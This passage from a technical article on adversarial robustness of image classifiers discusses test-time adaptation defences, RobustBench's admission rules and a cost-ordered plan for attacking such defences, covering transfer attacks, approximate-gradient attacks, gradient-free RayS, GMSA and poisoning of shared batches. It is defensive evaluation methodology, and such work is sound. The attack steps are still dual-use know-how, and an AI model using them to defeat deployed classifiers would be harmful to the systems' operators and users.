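With β = 6, TgRA's lead over DKL shrinks by more than half and nearly disappears under the stronger corruption. Choosing β by its score on the evaluation images gives a method an advantage that an operator without labels would not have. TgRA's lead over TRADES-U in the half-test-set experiment is much larger and doesn't depend on this choice.

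These results all assume that the adaptation images are harmless. An attacker who could add to them could influence a model that trains on them for 30 epochs. Bianchettin and colleagues cite research on test-time poisoning but don't attack their own adaptation data, so the robust accuracies apply only to models adapted on harmless images.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. As of May 2026, the rules on its package page still excluded most test-time adaptation defences. Croce and colleagues accept a model only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, it predicts without randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop during prediction. They explain that defences outside these limits, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

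Exclusion therefore means that the standard test is unsuitable for the defence, not that the defence fails. DENT and R-TPT don't qualify because both optimise during prediction. Interpretability-Guided Defense doesn't, but its random noise breaks the second rule, and without the noise it shows no gain. A model adapted with TgRA could qualify, since it is an ordinary static network once adaptation is finished.

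The benchmark also accepts adaptive evaluations and is meant to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. It includes SODEF, presumably because SODEF's neural ODE layer solves an equation rather than minimising a loss. SODEF's listed accuracy is the 64.20% from the combined transfer test, not its designers' own figure. At that accuracy, it ranks six places below the static model it was built on.

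### A test plan ordered by cost

An evaluator can save a lot of computation by starting with the tests that need the least. If the defence's combined score falls to its static model's score, the claim of improvement has failed and the remaining tests are optional. The compute estimates below assume 100-step searches.

1. **Fix the rules.** Write down the budget, what the attacker knows, which random choices stay secret, what the defence remembers between batches, and how much of each batch the attacker controls. Choose the defence's settings on images that the final test won't use.
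2. **Measure the baselines.** Record clean accuracy for the defence and the static model, then run AutoAttack on the static model. If the defence is random, repeat the clean test to see how often its answers change.
3. **Transfer high-loss perturbations.** This takes 100 gradient calculations per image for each loss and surrogate, and one run of the defence for each result. Check that the submitted images really differ from the originals.
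4. **Regroup the same images.** If the defence reads batches or a stream, submit the perturbed images again in mixed batches and sorted by class. This requires no new attack.
5. **Attack the full defence with approximate gradients.** A search takes about 100 runs of the defence per image, multiplied by the number of random draws. Try more than one approximation.
6. **Differentiate through the whole update.** This also needs a backward pass through every step, and often checkpointing to save memory. Check the gradient on a short version first.
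7. **Run attacks that need no gradients.** RayS with 10,000 queries needs 10,000 runs of the defence per image. For Hedge Defense, which takes 46 times as long as its base model, that equals 460,000 ordinary predictions, so a subset of the images may have to do.
8. **Rerun the defender's training.** For a defence that retrains, use GMSA with a loss suited to its rules. Ten rounds require at least ten training runs per batch.
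9. **Poison the update.** If users share a batch or a stream, attack some inputs and measure accuracy on the untouched ones. Report this figure separately.

Croce and colleagues list gradient-free attacks second. They come later here because each query to a slow defence takes a long time. An evaluator who suspects misleading gradients should still try these attacks on a few images early.

After the last attack, the evaluator chooses one perturbation per image, or one perturbed batch, and scores it with fresh randomness. If the evaluator publishes the perturbed images and the result for each, other researchers can run a paired comparison and add their own attacks to the worst case without repeating the whole evaluation.
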